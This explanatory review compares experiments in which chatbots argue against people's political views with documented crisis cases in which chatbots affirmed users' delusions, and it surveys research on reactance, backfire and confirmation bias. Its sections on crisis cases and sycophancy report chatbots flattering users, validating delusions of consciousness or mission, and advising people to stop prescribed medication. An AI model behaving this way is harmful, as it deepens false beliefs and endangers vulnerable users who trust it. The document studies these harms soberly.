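# AI that argues against people's beliefs and AI that affirms them: persuasion experiments compared with chatbot crisis cases

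## What is being compared, and what would "strongest influence" mean?

Two bodies of evidence bear on how strongly chatbots such as ChatGPT can change what people believe. Psychologists and political scientists run experiments in which a chatbot tries to persuade people of a position, usually a political one, that many of them reject. Clinicians, journalists and lawyers have collected cases in which people became delusional, harmed themselves or died during periods of heavy chatbot use. In these cases, though, the chatbot mostly told people that they were right.

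Counter-attitudinal persuasion means arguing for a position the listener initially rejects or doubts. Pro-attitudinal persuasion means arguing for a position the listener already leans toward. Validation means telling a person that their belief, feeling or plan is right or makes sense, with or without supporting arguments. For example, saying "of course you're angry" validates a feeling without arguing for anything.

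### The standard experiment

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, reports the largest persuasion experiments so far, which tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants in the United Kingdom. Each participant read statements of opinion on one issue, rated their agreement from 0 to 100 and explained the rating in writing. They then talked with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to argue for a set stance on that issue, using one of eight approaches, such as telling stories or supplying facts. The conversations lasted two to ten turns, with an average of seven turns over nine minutes. Afterwards, participants rated the same statements again.

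A control group gave the same ratings without any persuasive conversation. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference between the two groups' average final ratings. For example, if the chat group ended at 58 and the control group at 49, the effect would be nine points. The actual average effect was 9.4 points. Without a control group, a researcher could mistake a change caused by answering the same question twice for persuasion.

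*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) uses the same design, with at least three exchanges. Control groups vary more. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), the control group watched an unrelated video or looked at a blank page. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), which measures how discussing policy with a chatbot shifts opinions, the control group chatted with the bot about travel. The travel chat is the stricter baseline because it also removes any effect of talking to a chatbot at all.

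In the standard experiment, researchers fix the chatbot's stance in advance, so it argues against some participants' views and supports others'. Only a breakdown by starting position separates the two groups. Starting positions also limit how much change the scale can measure. A participant who starts at 95 on a 100-point scale can rise by at most five points. This limit near the end of a scale is called a ceiling effect. Hackenburg and colleagues chose the issues for their first round partly because public support for them was moderate, which left room for opinions to shift.

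### The crisis cases

A crisis case is a documented case of delusions, self-harm, suicide or a similar breakdown during heavy chatbot use. In many cases, an adult starts using a chatbot for company, creative projects or office work. Over weeks or months, the talk turns to the idea that the chatbot is conscious, or that the user has made a discovery in physics or received a spiritual mission. The chatbot praises the idea and elaborates on it. The user sleeps less, withdraws from friends and dismisses relatives who object. Some lose a job or a partner, some go into hospital, and a few have died. Researchers call the conversation itself a delusional spiral, a long exchange in which a user grows steadily more certain of a false belief while the chatbot affirms it. Other crisis cases centre on despair or a plan for suicide but involve no delusion.

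*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic collection of such accounts. It analyses 185 reports that affected people, relatives and friends sent to a support group, the Human Line Project. Clinicians judged that 102 of the reports described delusions, most often a belief that the AI was conscious. Of all 185 reports, more than half mentioned social isolation and four described a suicide.

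The clinicians found that the chatbot had validated the belief in 50 of the 102 delusion reports. That share is probably too low, since the form for relatives and friends had no question about what the chatbot had said. Transcripts show more of what chatbots said. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label 391,562 messages in 19 users' chat logs and found markers of sycophancy in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages. Both samples consist largely of people who came forward because they felt harmed, so neither gives a rate for chatbot users in general.

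### Agreement, origin and intent

Accounts of the two settings often conflate three facts about a conversation: who raised the chatbot's position, whether that position agrees with the user's, and whether anyone meant to persuade.

Agreement is the most familiar of these. It is known as sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when that is not warranted. A chatbot can do either without the other. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 70 papers and separates responses to the user's positions from responses to the user as a person. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user writes that they think they did something wrong, and the chatbot replies that they did not. The reply flatters the user by contradicting them.

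The origin of a belief is harder to identify from a transcript. A user may arrive with the belief, or the chatbot may introduce an idea that the user takes up, and then agree with its own suggestion. By the tenth message, the two conversations can look identical. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) found statistical signs of influence in both directions in such logs, so attributing a belief to the user or the chatbot alone may be too simple.

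In the persuasion experiments, researchers intentionally instructed the AI to persuade. A chatbot that agrees with users can influence their beliefs without any such intent. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated a chatbot that only supported whatever opinion the user had just voiced, without favoring any particular belief. Some simulated users still became almost certain of a falsehood.

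Experiments with agreeing chatbots fall between the persuasion experiments and the crisis cases. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that either took their side or did not.

| Setting | Chatbot's position compared with the user's | Who raised it | Intent to persuade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard persuasion experiment | Opposed for some participants, shared by others | The researchers | Yes, in the chatbot's instructions |
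| Experiment with an agreeing chatbot | Shared | The participant, within a topic the researchers set | An instruction to agree, with no target belief |
| Crisis case | Mostly shared | The user, the chatbot or both | Usually none that anyone has shown |

The top and bottom rows differ in every column. They also differ in length, from nine minutes in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues to a median of 12 months of chatbot use among the 64 reports to Morrin and colleagues that gave a figure. If the crisis cases turn out to show the stronger influence, the chatbot's agreement with users is only one possible reason.

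### Why chatbots tend to agree

Developers train a chatbot in stages. It first learns to predict text from a large collection of writing (pre-training), then to imitate sample answers to requests (instruction tuning). In a later stage, preference training, people compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the developers adjust the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If the raters prefer answers that agree with them, the reward model learns to give those answers higher scores. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) reported that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred.

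In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out that, under light training pressure, agreement with a user's false belief increases if agreeing answers earn a higher average reward than correcting ones. To see how often this happens, they took questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement earned more on roughly 30–40% of the questions and correction earned more on the majority, so the bias towards agreement is milder than usually described.

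Human ratings may not be the main source of sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three sycophancy tests on three openly documented models after every stage of training. By the end of instruction tuning, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they would have after preference training, and preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons. These models are small, and large commercial ones may differ. The two findings are compatible because, in the mathematical analysis by Shapira and colleagues, preference training has almost nothing to amplify when a model hardly ever agrees with the error beforehand. Ratings seem to strengthen a tendency that comes from earlier stages of training.

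Developers also have a commercial reason to leave sycophancy in place. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants rated the agreeing chatbot's answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. But a model can become more sycophantic than its developer wants. In April 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), which scores agreement and flattery separately, found no substantial upward trend across models over time.

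### Measuring influence

A person who ends a conversation with a firm belief has not necessarily been influenced by it. Influence is a difference:

influence = outcome after the conversation − outcome in the counterfactual

The counterfactual is what would have happened to the same person without the chatbot, or with a chatbot that behaved differently. Nobody can observe both outcomes in one person, so experimenters assign people to groups at random and measure the average difference between the groups.

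The crisis cases have no control group, and Mehta and colleagues note that it would be unethical to create one by deliberately exposing people to a chatbot that encourages delusions. A sceptic can therefore argue that the delusions would have developed anyway. Radio and television have long supplied the content of delusions without necessarily causing them. A chatbot that objected might not have done better either, since contradicting a delusion often fails.

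Even in an experiment, the answer depends on what the researchers compare the chatbot with. Suppose people's confidence in a view ends at 75 after talking to an agreeing chatbot, 73 after a neutral one and 68 after a challenging one. The effect of agreement is then two points compared with the neutral chatbot and seven compared with the challenging one, but five of those seven points are the difference between the neutral and challenging chatbots. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) uses a neutral chatbot as its main comparison for this reason and adds a challenging one in two of its studies.

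The comparison also depends on which outcome is measured. The usual choice is the average shift in points on the scale, which favours AI that argues against people's beliefs, because someone at 20 has 80 points of room to move up and someone at 90 has only ten. AI that affirms beliefs may instead increase attitude extremity, the distance of a person's position from the midpoint of the scale. Or it may leave the position unchanged and increase attitude certainty, how sure a person is that the position is correct. Rathje and colleagues measured extremity and certainty separately in experiments that Iyer (2025) summarises in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*.

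An average also doesn't show how many people moved far. A mean shift of two points could come from everyone moving by two, or from one person in fifty moving by a hundred. If chatbots do cause crisis cases, the effect is concentrated in a few people. The Human Line Project had documented almost 300 cases by the time Chandra and colleagues wrote, while ChatGPT has around 900 million weekly users. The true number is unknown and surely larger, but an experiment with a few thousand participants would not detect an outcome anywhere near that rare.

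Behaviour is a stricter test of influence than any rating. Experiments mostly measure opinions and stated intentions, whereas some people in the crisis cases acted on what they had come to believe. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) lists reports of chatbots advising users to stop taking prescribed medication. Influence can also be judged by how long it lasts. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after a month and found that 36–42% of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. The crisis cases offer no equivalent figure because many of these users kept chatting, which makes it hard to tell how long their beliefs would have lasted without daily reinforcement.

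### The hypothesis

The hypothesis being tested is that chatbots influence people most when they agree with them, because people resist opposition but not agreement. This resistance could come from reactance, the urge to resist or do the opposite when people feel their freedom to choose is threatened. It could also come from motivated reasoning, which is judging evidence by whether its conclusion is welcome, for instance by searching harder for flaws in unwelcome evidence. At the extreme, resistance would produce a backfire effect, in which arguing against a belief strengthens it. An agreeing chatbot would avoid this resistance and benefit from confirmation bias, the tendency to seek, interpret and remember evidence in ways that favour existing beliefs.

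The hypothesis could be wrong in two ways. People may not resist much when an AI argues against them. The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues give some reason to suspect this, since participants who disagreed at the start moved by 15.2 points on average, compared with 9.4 for all participants. An AI's agreement may also add little, because someone already leaning toward a belief might have become just as certain alone, with a search engine, or with a sympathetic friend.

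## Do people resist when someone argues against their beliefs?

The hypothesis assumes that people resist opposition. Psychologists tested that assumption for decades before chatbots existed, using videos, news articles and human counsellors. They have two main explanations for resistance: people may object to the pressure, which is called reactance, or to the conclusion, which leads to motivated reasoning. There is good evidence that both happen, but much weaker evidence that either one usually stops people from changing their minds.

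### Resistance to pressure

The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed reactance theory in 1966. It holds that when someone threatens a freedom that a person believes they have, to do or think something, the threat produces reactance and the person then tries to restore the freedom. *When Visual Communication Backfires* applies the theory to climate campaigns in Switzerland.

Suppose a state raises its drinking age from 18 to 21, so a 19-year-old student can no longer drink legally. The student can restore the freedom directly by drinking anyway. Less directly, the student might watch friends drink or turn against the lawmakers, and beer may become more attractive than before. Reactance theory also predicts that reactance is stronger when the freedom matters more, so a student who never drank should hardly mind.

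In persuasion, the threatened freedom is usually the freedom to make up one's own mind. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* includes in this the freedom not to take a position, so someone with no opinion on a subject can feel reactance when another person pushes them to form one.

Researchers had no agreed way to measure reactance until James Dillard and Lijiang Shen proposed one in 2005. They treated it as a mix of anger and negative thoughts, such as counter-arguments, that follows a perceived threat to freedom. *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video*, a trial with 4,013 participants, used Dillard and Shen's questions. Participants rated how far the message had tried to pressure or manipulate them and how irritated, annoyed, aggravated and angry it made them feel. They also reported whether their thoughts while watching had been mostly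 unfavourable.

Dillard and Shen called their model "intertwined" because it treats the anger and the thoughts as parts of a single state. Rival models reduced reactance to one of the two or treated them as separate processes. A later meta-analysis of 20 studies by Stephen Rains supported the intertwined model, according to *Legitimate vs. illegitimate restrictions*.

People who respond to a message with anger and negative thoughts, known as reactance, tend to be persuaded less, but the link is modest. The meta-analysis *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025) found that persuasion had a correlation of −0.23 with anger and −0.18 with negative thoughts. Squaring these correlations shows that anger accounts for about 5% of the variation in persuasion and negative thoughts for about 3%. Even that may overstate the effect of reactance, since people who already reject a position are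 probably both angrier at the message and harder to persuade.

Forceful wording can trigger resistance. PsyPost's *Forceful language makes people resist health advice* describes a meta-analysis of studies that compared forceful messages with suggestive ones, which use words such as "could" and "consider". The forceful messages made people feel threatened, but adding more forceful features did not reliably strengthen the reaction, so context seems to matter too. An obvious intention to persuade also triggers resistance, because listeners see that someone wants to make the decision for them.

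Reactance theory predicts resistance to pushy persuasion, even from someone on the listener's own side, and much less resistance to a polite opponent. The trigger is a threat to freedom, and disagreement alone doesn't create one. In their questions about threat, Dillard and Shen don't ask whether participants disagreed with the message. A doctor who orders a patient to take a walk they were about to take threatens their freedom without disagreeing with them, while a friend who says "I see it differently, but it's up to you" disagrees but leaves them free to choose. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* separates threats to freedom from two other motives for resisting, reluctance to change and concern about deception.

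### Resistance to unwelcome conclusions

Motivated reasoning should make people resist even a polite opponent, because they object to the conclusion itself. For the classic experiment in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) recruited 48 Stanford undergraduates, half of whom supported the death penalty and half of whom opposed it. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other finding the opposite. They saw the results first, then details and criticisms of the method, and rated each study from −8 to 8.

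Students who supported the death penalty gave the study that favoured it an average of 1.5 for quality and the other study −1.6. Opponents gave them −2.1 and −0.3. After reading both studies, supporters said they had become 1.5 points more supportive, and opponents said they had become 1.7 points less supportive. Psychologists call this divergence attitude polarization.

Later work studied how people arrive at such lopsided ratings. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found that people spent longer on arguments that contradicted their beliefs, tried harder to refute them and then judged them weaker than arguments on their own side. This uneven scrutiny is called disconfirmation bias.

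*Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (Taber and Lodge, 2006) brought the idea into political science with two experiments on 126 and 136 students. Taber and Lodge suspected that the arguments in earlier studies had been too bland to provoke anyone, so they took theirs from real campaigners, including the National Rifle Association. Students answered six questions about gun control or affirmative action, rated four arguments for the policy and four against, and then answered the six questions again. The researchers told them to set their feelings aside and to expect to explain the controversy to other students.

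The students still rated arguments for their own side as stronger and argued mainly against opposing ones. Their attitudes also became more extreme, especially among those with the strongest opinions and the most political knowledge. Taber and Lodge had predicted the effect of knowledge, reasoning that informed people can think of more objections to an argument they dislike.

Both experiments are weaker evidence of resistance than they look, because every participant read both sides. A supporter of gun control who ends up more supportive may have found the four supporting arguments persuasive. To measure the effect of opposing arguments, researchers have to give them to some people and withhold them from others.

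Lord and colleagues also relied on students' own reports of how much they had changed. Taber and Lodge call that evidence unconvincing and note that several attempts to find polarization by comparing attitudes before and after had failed. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that mixed evidence occasionally pushes people from a moderate position to an extreme one. Some of the apparent polarization came from people who started without a view and settled on one.

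### The search for a backfire effect

The strongest form of resistance is the backfire effect, in which a correction strengthens the belief it disputes. For some years this effect looked well established. The main source was *When Corrections Fail* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2008), a working paper that was published in a journal in 2010. In the first of its four experiments, 130 undergraduates read a mock news article about a statement by President Bush that could suggest Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction before the US invasion. Some students read a version that added that nobody had found any. Conservatives who read this correction became more convinced that the weapons had existed. Nyhan and Reifler reported several backfires across the four experiments, as well as a milder outcome in which the correction failed to reduce the false belief among the people most inclined to hold it.

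Wood and Porter (2016), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, looked for more cases of backfire. They ran five experiments with more than 10,100 people, correcting politicians' claims on 52 issues, and found none. Corrections worked on 85% of the issues for liberals, 96% for moderates and 83% for conservatives, according to Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018). People were especially willing to accept a correction that embarrassed the other party. Wood and Porter told Poynter (2016), a journalism institute, that they were not discarding decades of research on motivated reasoning. Their results are compatible with that research because people can favour welcome facts and still accept unwelcome ones.

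Some backfires have been harder to dismiss. Nyhan and colleagues found in 2014 that correcting a myth about vaccines could make people who were wary of vaccines less willing to get vaccinated, and a 2015 study repeated the result. An intention to do something with one's own body may be harder to shift than a belief about Iraq. But such cases are exceptions, and Nyhan's own later work is part of the evidence for that.

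Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, made the comparison missing from the classic experiments. They randomly assigned people to different information, measured opinions on separate occasions, and analyzed supporters and opponents of each policy separately. They defined a backfire, which they called "backlash", as information moving a group's average opinion away from the position it supported.

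Their first experiment was a hard test. It surveyed 2,122 Americans about gun control within weeks of the 2016 mass shooting in Orlando. Information against gun control cut support for stricter laws by about seven percentage points among people who had favoured them, although it hardly changed anyone's views on specific policies. The second experiment showed 1,169 people pairs of videos about the minimum wage. The third updated the 1979 death penalty study, with 686 participants who read different combinations of favourable, unfavourable and inconclusive reports. (Both totals are the corrected ones from a later *Errata* note.)

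Across the three experiments, 23 of 24 estimated effects pointed in the direction of the information. The exception was tiny and could easily have been chance. The estimates also allow a comparison between people who disagreed with a message at the start and people who already agreed with it:

| Message and outcome | Shift among people who disagreed | Shift among people who agreed |
|---|---|---|
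| Two videos for a higher minimum wage: support, 1 to 7 | +0.77 | +0.35 |
| Two videos against it: support, 1 to 7 | −0.48 | −0.13 |
| Two videos for a higher minimum wage: preferred hourly wage | +$0.60 | +$1.40 |
| Two videos against it: preferred hourly wage | −$1.70 | −$0.70 |
| One report that the death penalty reduces crime: belief that it does, 1 to 7 | +0.31 | +0.12 |
| One report that the death penalty increases crime: belief that it reduces crime, 1 to 7 | −0.36 | −0.20 |

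The minimum wage figures are relative to people who watched one video from each side. In five of the six rows, the people who disagreed moved further than those who agreed. Many of the differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates, and a ceiling effect probably explains some of them. Supporters of a higher minimum wage in the comparison group already averaged 6.3 out of 7, which left little room to rise. When participants gave a dollar amount instead, the favourable videos moved supporters more than opponents. Even so, the overall pattern is the opposite of what one would expect if disagreement were a serious obstacle to persuasion.

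Guess and Coppock point out that an average cannot rule out backfire in individuals. If nine people move two points towards a message and one moves five points away, the average shift is still 1.3 points towards it. They also doubt that their results extend to bitter disputes in which the two sides insult each other.

### How people can dislike a message and still learn from it

Coppock (2021) generalizes from these results in *Persuasion in Parallel*. He argues that when people on opposite sides of an issue receive the same persuasive information, they move in the same direction by about the same amount, so they still disagree afterwards. The effects are usually small, around five percentage points for something like an opinion article, and about a third to a half of the effect remains after ten days.

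One of his examples is a newspaper article in which the Republican senator Rand Paul argued for a flat income tax. In a group recruited online, reading it raised support for the tax by 1.13 points on a seven-point scale among Republicans and 0.54 among Democrats. Among policy professionals, support rose by 0.52 points for Republicans and 0.29 for Democrats, but the increase for Democrats was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Ten days later, the online group retained 80% of the effect among Republicans and 58% among Democrats.

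"About the same amount" understates a two-to-one difference. Coppock accepts that the strict version of his claim, that effects are identical for everyone, is false, and he mainly defends the weaker claim that backfire does not occur. The flat tax result also shows that sympathetic listeners sometimes move further, so the pattern in the table above is not a general rule. But Democrats did move towards a Republican senator's tax plan, which would be unexpected if people strongly resisted arguments against their beliefs.

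Coppock makes an exception for group cues, which tell people who supports a policy without giving any reason to support it. Learning that congressional Republicans back a bill tends to raise support among Republicans and lower it among Democrats. In some apparent backfires, people may therefore be reacting to which side the messenger is on, even when the message contains arguments.

He attributes the rest to earlier researchers confusing what people think of a message with how it affects them. In the death penalty experiments, for example, Guess and Coppock's participants were as biased as the Stanford students when judging the studies, and when asked how their views had changed, the two sides reported moving apart. But comparing randomly assigned groups showed that both sides had moved towards the evidence.

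Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, shows why this is possible. In its simplest form:

new odds = old odds × how much likelier the evidence is if the claim is true

Suppose an opponent of the death penalty thinks there is a 20% chance that it deters murder, which is odds of 1 to 4. She reads a study that found deterrence. If she trusted it, she might judge the result four times as likely with real deterrence as without it, and her estimate would rise to 50%. But she thinks the study is shoddy and criticizes its methods, so she judges the result only one and a half times as likely. Her estimate still moves towards the study's conclusion, rising to about 27%.

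The study would backfire only if she took it as evidence against deterrence. She might reason that the other side's case must be hopeless if this is the best evidence it can produce. Guess and Coppock accept that Bayesian reasoning allows for this. But a low opinion of the study isn't enough to make it backfire, and disconfirmation bias by itself only weakens persuasion.

### When the belief is part of someone's life

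Survey participants can change their minds about the minimum wage without giving anything up. Counsellors ask problem drinkers for much more, and they have tested confrontation directly. In *Enhancing motivation for change in problem drinking*, Miller, Benefield and Tonigan (1993) offered 42 problem drinkers a two-session check-up and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group had a counsellor who confronted them about their drinking and told them what to do. Another had a client-centred counsellor, who mostly listened and helped them work out their own reasons to change. The third group waited and had the check-up later.

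Confronting clients produced significantly more resistance, and clients who resisted more had worse outcomes a year later. The more a counsellor confronted a client, the more that client was drinking after a year. This correlation was 0.65, far stronger than the correlations between reactance and persuasion in the message studies.

The trial did not show that confrontation makes people drink more, though it is often cited as evidence for this. The two counselling styles did not differ in their overall effect on drinking, which fell by 57% within six weeks across the trial. With only 42 people in three groups, a real difference could easily have gone undetected. The correlation between confrontation and drinking could also run the other way, since a counsellor may confront a client more often because that client is drinking heavily and refuses to discuss it. Because clients were randomly assigned,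 the trial does show that confrontation caused resistance, but not that the resistance caused the drinking.

Other clinical research suggests that the right approach depends on the patient. *Adapting psychotherapy to patient reactance level*, a meta-analysis of 13 controlled studies with 1,208 patients, found that highly reactant patients did better when their therapists were less directive. The effect size was 0.79 standard deviations, which is large for psychotherapy. Averaging the results across all patients would hide much of this difference between patients.

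Miller developed motivational interviewing for clients who are reluctant, ambivalent or defensive. The counsellor still pursues a goal, such as getting the client to drink less, but does so by drawing out the client's own reasons for change. The Society of Clinical Psychology's *Motivational Interviewing, Motivational Enhancement Therapy (MET), and MET plus CBT* rates the research support for these treatments as strong. A counsellor can therefore oppose what a client is doing without arguing against the client. Most persuasion experiments do not test this approach.

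People may respond differently to argument in counselling than in a survey. Drinking may be part of how a client sees themselves and who their friends are, so admitting a problem means accepting an unwelcome label. Quitting is a sacrifice they would have to make every evening. The client also has to face the counsellor again, and may care more about not losing the argument than about whether the counsellor is right. Reactance theory predicts more resistance under these conditions because the threatened freedom matters more to the client.

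Commitment could have a similar effect. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), Leon Festinger and colleagues studied a group whose predicted doomsday did not come. They argued that people who have taken irrevocable steps because of a belief often become more convinced of it after it is clearly disproved. Coppock quotes this as a classic statement of backfire and rejects it as an account of how people respond to political information. But his experiments covered issues such as the flat tax and free trade, and few participants are likely to have given up a job or a marriage over those.

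## How does agreement strengthen beliefs people already hold?

The other half of the hypothesis is that agreement influences people easily because of confirmation bias, a term for several separate habits of finding and judging evidence. Beliefs can also grow stronger when people hear that others share them, or when people state them repeatedly. Each of these processes may affect a person's position, certainty or behaviour, but not always all three.

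### Looking for evidence that fits

In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule and asked them to discover it. The students proposed other sets of three numbers, and Wason said whether each one fitted. He told them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident.

The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. One 19-year-old student tried 8, 10, 12, then 14, 16, 18, then 20, 22, 24, then 1, 3, 5. All of them fitted, so she announced that the rule was to add two each time. Wason said that was wrong. She tried 2, 6, 10 and 1, 50, 99, and announced that the middle number was the average of the other two. That was also wrong, and her next two announcements were nearly the same rule in different words. Finally she tried 1, 4, 9, her first set with unequal gaps. It fitted,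 and she got the answer on her fifth announcement, after 17 minutes.

Only six students announced the right rule on their first attempt. They had tried eight sets on average, compared with 3.7 for the 22 students whose first announcement was wrong, and more of their sets contradicted their own guesses.

Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, offer a less damning explanation than a desire to be right. They argue that people use a positive test strategy, which means testing cases they expect to fit. For someone who thinks the rule is "increase by two", 6, 8, 10 is a positive test and 2, 4, 7 is a negative one. Positive tests can't expose the mistake in Wason's task, because every set that increases by two also increases. If the rule had been "three even numbers", the positive test 1, 3, 5 would have refuted the guess at once. If the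 rule had been "consecutive even numbers", which is narrower than the guess, only positive tests could have refuted it.

Positive testing, or checking cases expected to fit a guess, is often sensible, and people use it even when they have no stake in the answer. Klayman and Ha note that after a run of positive tests, people often became quite confident in their original guess, even though the guess itself had not changed. Wason answered his students accurately about every set of numbers, but they drew false confidence from his answers because they asked only about sets for which the answer was bound to be yes.

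### Choosing what to read

In a typical experiment on selective exposure, participants state an opinion or make a decision and then choose what to read from a list of article titles. Half the articles support their view and half oppose it. *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* (Hart, Albarracín and colleagues, 2009) combined results from 300 samples of this kind. People preferred supporting information by 0.36 standard deviations, a moderate effect, which means they were almost twice as likely to choose it as opposing information.

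Put the other way, people chose the opposing side about a third of the time. Dolores Albarracín called this good news in a release from the Illinois News Bureau, and pointed out that people who love a house still have it inspected before they buy it. The preference also varied a great deal with the circumstances:

| Circumstances compared | Preference for supporting information, in standard deviations |
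|---|---|
| Issue tied to the person's values / not tied to them | 0.51 / 0.24 |
| Closed-minded people / open-minded people | 0.69 / 0.11 |
| Low confidence in the belief / high confidence | 0.45 / 0.23 |
| No support or challenge just beforehand / support just beforehand | 0.38 / 0.16 |
| Supporting information more useful for the task / opposing information more useful | 0.54 / −0.39 |

The negative figure means that people preferred opposing information when they needed it, for example to prepare for a debate.

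The rows on confidence and support fit poorly with the idea that validation makes people avoid other views. Hart and colleagues think people seek supportive reading partly to relieve the discomfort of doubt, so people who already feel secure need less of it. If so, a chatbot that reassured users might leave them more willing to read the other side. But the evidence for this is thin. In the studies that varied what participants heard beforehand, the preference for supportive reading was almost the same after support (0.16) as after neither support nor challenge (0.15). Commitment also works against this effect, since the preference was 0.42 among highly committed people, and people who are confident in a belief are often committed to it too.

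These experiments measure what people choose to read, not what they believe afterwards. At most, they suggest that people will keep their beliefs and stay certain of them because they encounter fewer objections. Remembering supportive information better may also help beliefs last slightly. Hart and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis that found a bias of 0.23 towards remembering such information, but flaws in the older studies had inflated that figure.

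A 1965 review by Jonathan Freedman and David Sears found that people in laboratory experiments did not consistently prefer information they agreed with. It did find strong selective exposure in everyday life, where people's surroundings mostly supply such information and people may not need to choose it. A chatbot that agrees with its user would have a similar effect, so a user willing to read an objection might still not come across one.

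### Asking less of welcome evidence

People hold evidence to different standards depending on whether they like the conclusion it supports. According to the psychologist Thomas Gilovich, people who like a conclusion ask "Can I believe this?", and they can usually find some support for it. People who dislike it ask "Must I believe this?", and almost any evidence has a flaw that lets them answer no.

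Peter Ditto and David Lopez tested this in 1992 in experiments described in Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*. They told participants they were being tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each participant put a drop of saliva on a test strip and waited to see whether it changed colour. Some were told that a change meant they had the deficiency, and others that it meant they did not. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed. Participants hoping for a change waited longer before accepting the result than those hoping for none.

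In another of their experiments, participants judged a student's intelligence by turning over cards with unflattering information. Decision Science News reports that people who liked the student kept turning over cards, looking for something nice to say, while people who disliked the student stopped after a few.

A welcome conclusion can also make people worse at spotting errors. In *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task*, Dawson, Gilovich and Regan used a questionnaire to sort 44 Cornell students into people with strong, changeable emotions and people with mild, steady ones. The students then had to check a claim about a group of monks and rabbis, such as that every man with mild emotions had died early. They saw four cards, each with a man's emotional type on one side and his age at death on the other. The visible sides read "low", "high", "early death" and "late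 death", and the students could turn over two.

To test the claim that men with mild emotions die early, students had to choose the "low" and "late death" cards, because only a man with mild emotions who died late would disprove it. Most people overlook the second card. Among students whose own emotional type supposedly died early, 46% chose correctly, compared with 10% of the others. The threatened students looked for a counterexample, which most of the others didn't do.

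Double standards affect how much evidence people need before accepting a conclusion, but whether accepting it changes their position depends on what they believed before. Edwards and Smith's participants took agreeable arguments at face value, but they already believed what those arguments supported. In the enzyme experiment, people hoped they were healthy but didn't know whether they were, so an easily accepted result could take them from doubt to belief. Agreement can strengthen belief much more in people who only hope something is true than in people who already believe it.

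### Hearing that others agree

*Social Corroboration and Opinion Extremity* (Baron and colleagues, 1996) reports four studies that give the broadest evidence that agreement strengthens opinions. In one, college women rated how attractive they found other people and then learned that someone else agreed or disagreed. Their ratings became more extreme after agreement and less extreme after disagreement. In another, dental patients gave more extreme ratings of how comfortable the dentist's chair was after fellow patients or the dentist had agreed with them. In a third, participants whose opinions had been corroborated gave more money to charity and were more confident in their views.

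Agreement can therefore affect people's positions, certainty and actions. Certainty seems to change first, since the fourth study found signs that people took more extreme positions because they had become more confident. The other person's opinion also affected participants' confidence more when they had seen what they were rating only briefly, and so had little information of their own to rely on.

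Both agreement and disagreement changed people's ratings, so these results do not show that agreement is stronger. Most of these opinions were also not deeply held. For example, a patient who has just sat down in a dentist's chair has no long-standing view of it. The effects might be quite different for a person's politics or sense of having a mission.

Petrocelli, Tormala and Rucker (2007), in *Unpacking attitude certainty*, divided certainty into clarity, the sense of knowing what one thinks, and correctness, the sense that what one thinks is right. Learning that many others agreed raised correctness, while repeatedly stating an opinion raised clarity. Both made people more resistant to opposing messages. Agreement could therefore matter most later, when someone else tries to change the person's mind.

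A chatbot can't form a majority, but it may sound like one. According to Weaver (2007), people who hear one person repeat an opinion several times can come to think that many people hold it. A single partner can also raise people's confidence without improving their judgement. Koriat (2018) describes research in which pairs who discussed a question became more confident in their joint decision, even when it was less accurate than the decisions they had made alone.

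### Persuading oneself

Repeating a belief can also strengthen it, even when people hear nothing new. When like-minded people discuss an issue, they often end up with more extreme views, an effect called group polarization. The classic explanations are that members hear new arguments and compare themselves with one another. In *The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions*, Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) suspected that members also become more extreme partly because they repeat their own views. They varied how often participants stated their attitudes, and both of their studies supported this explanation.

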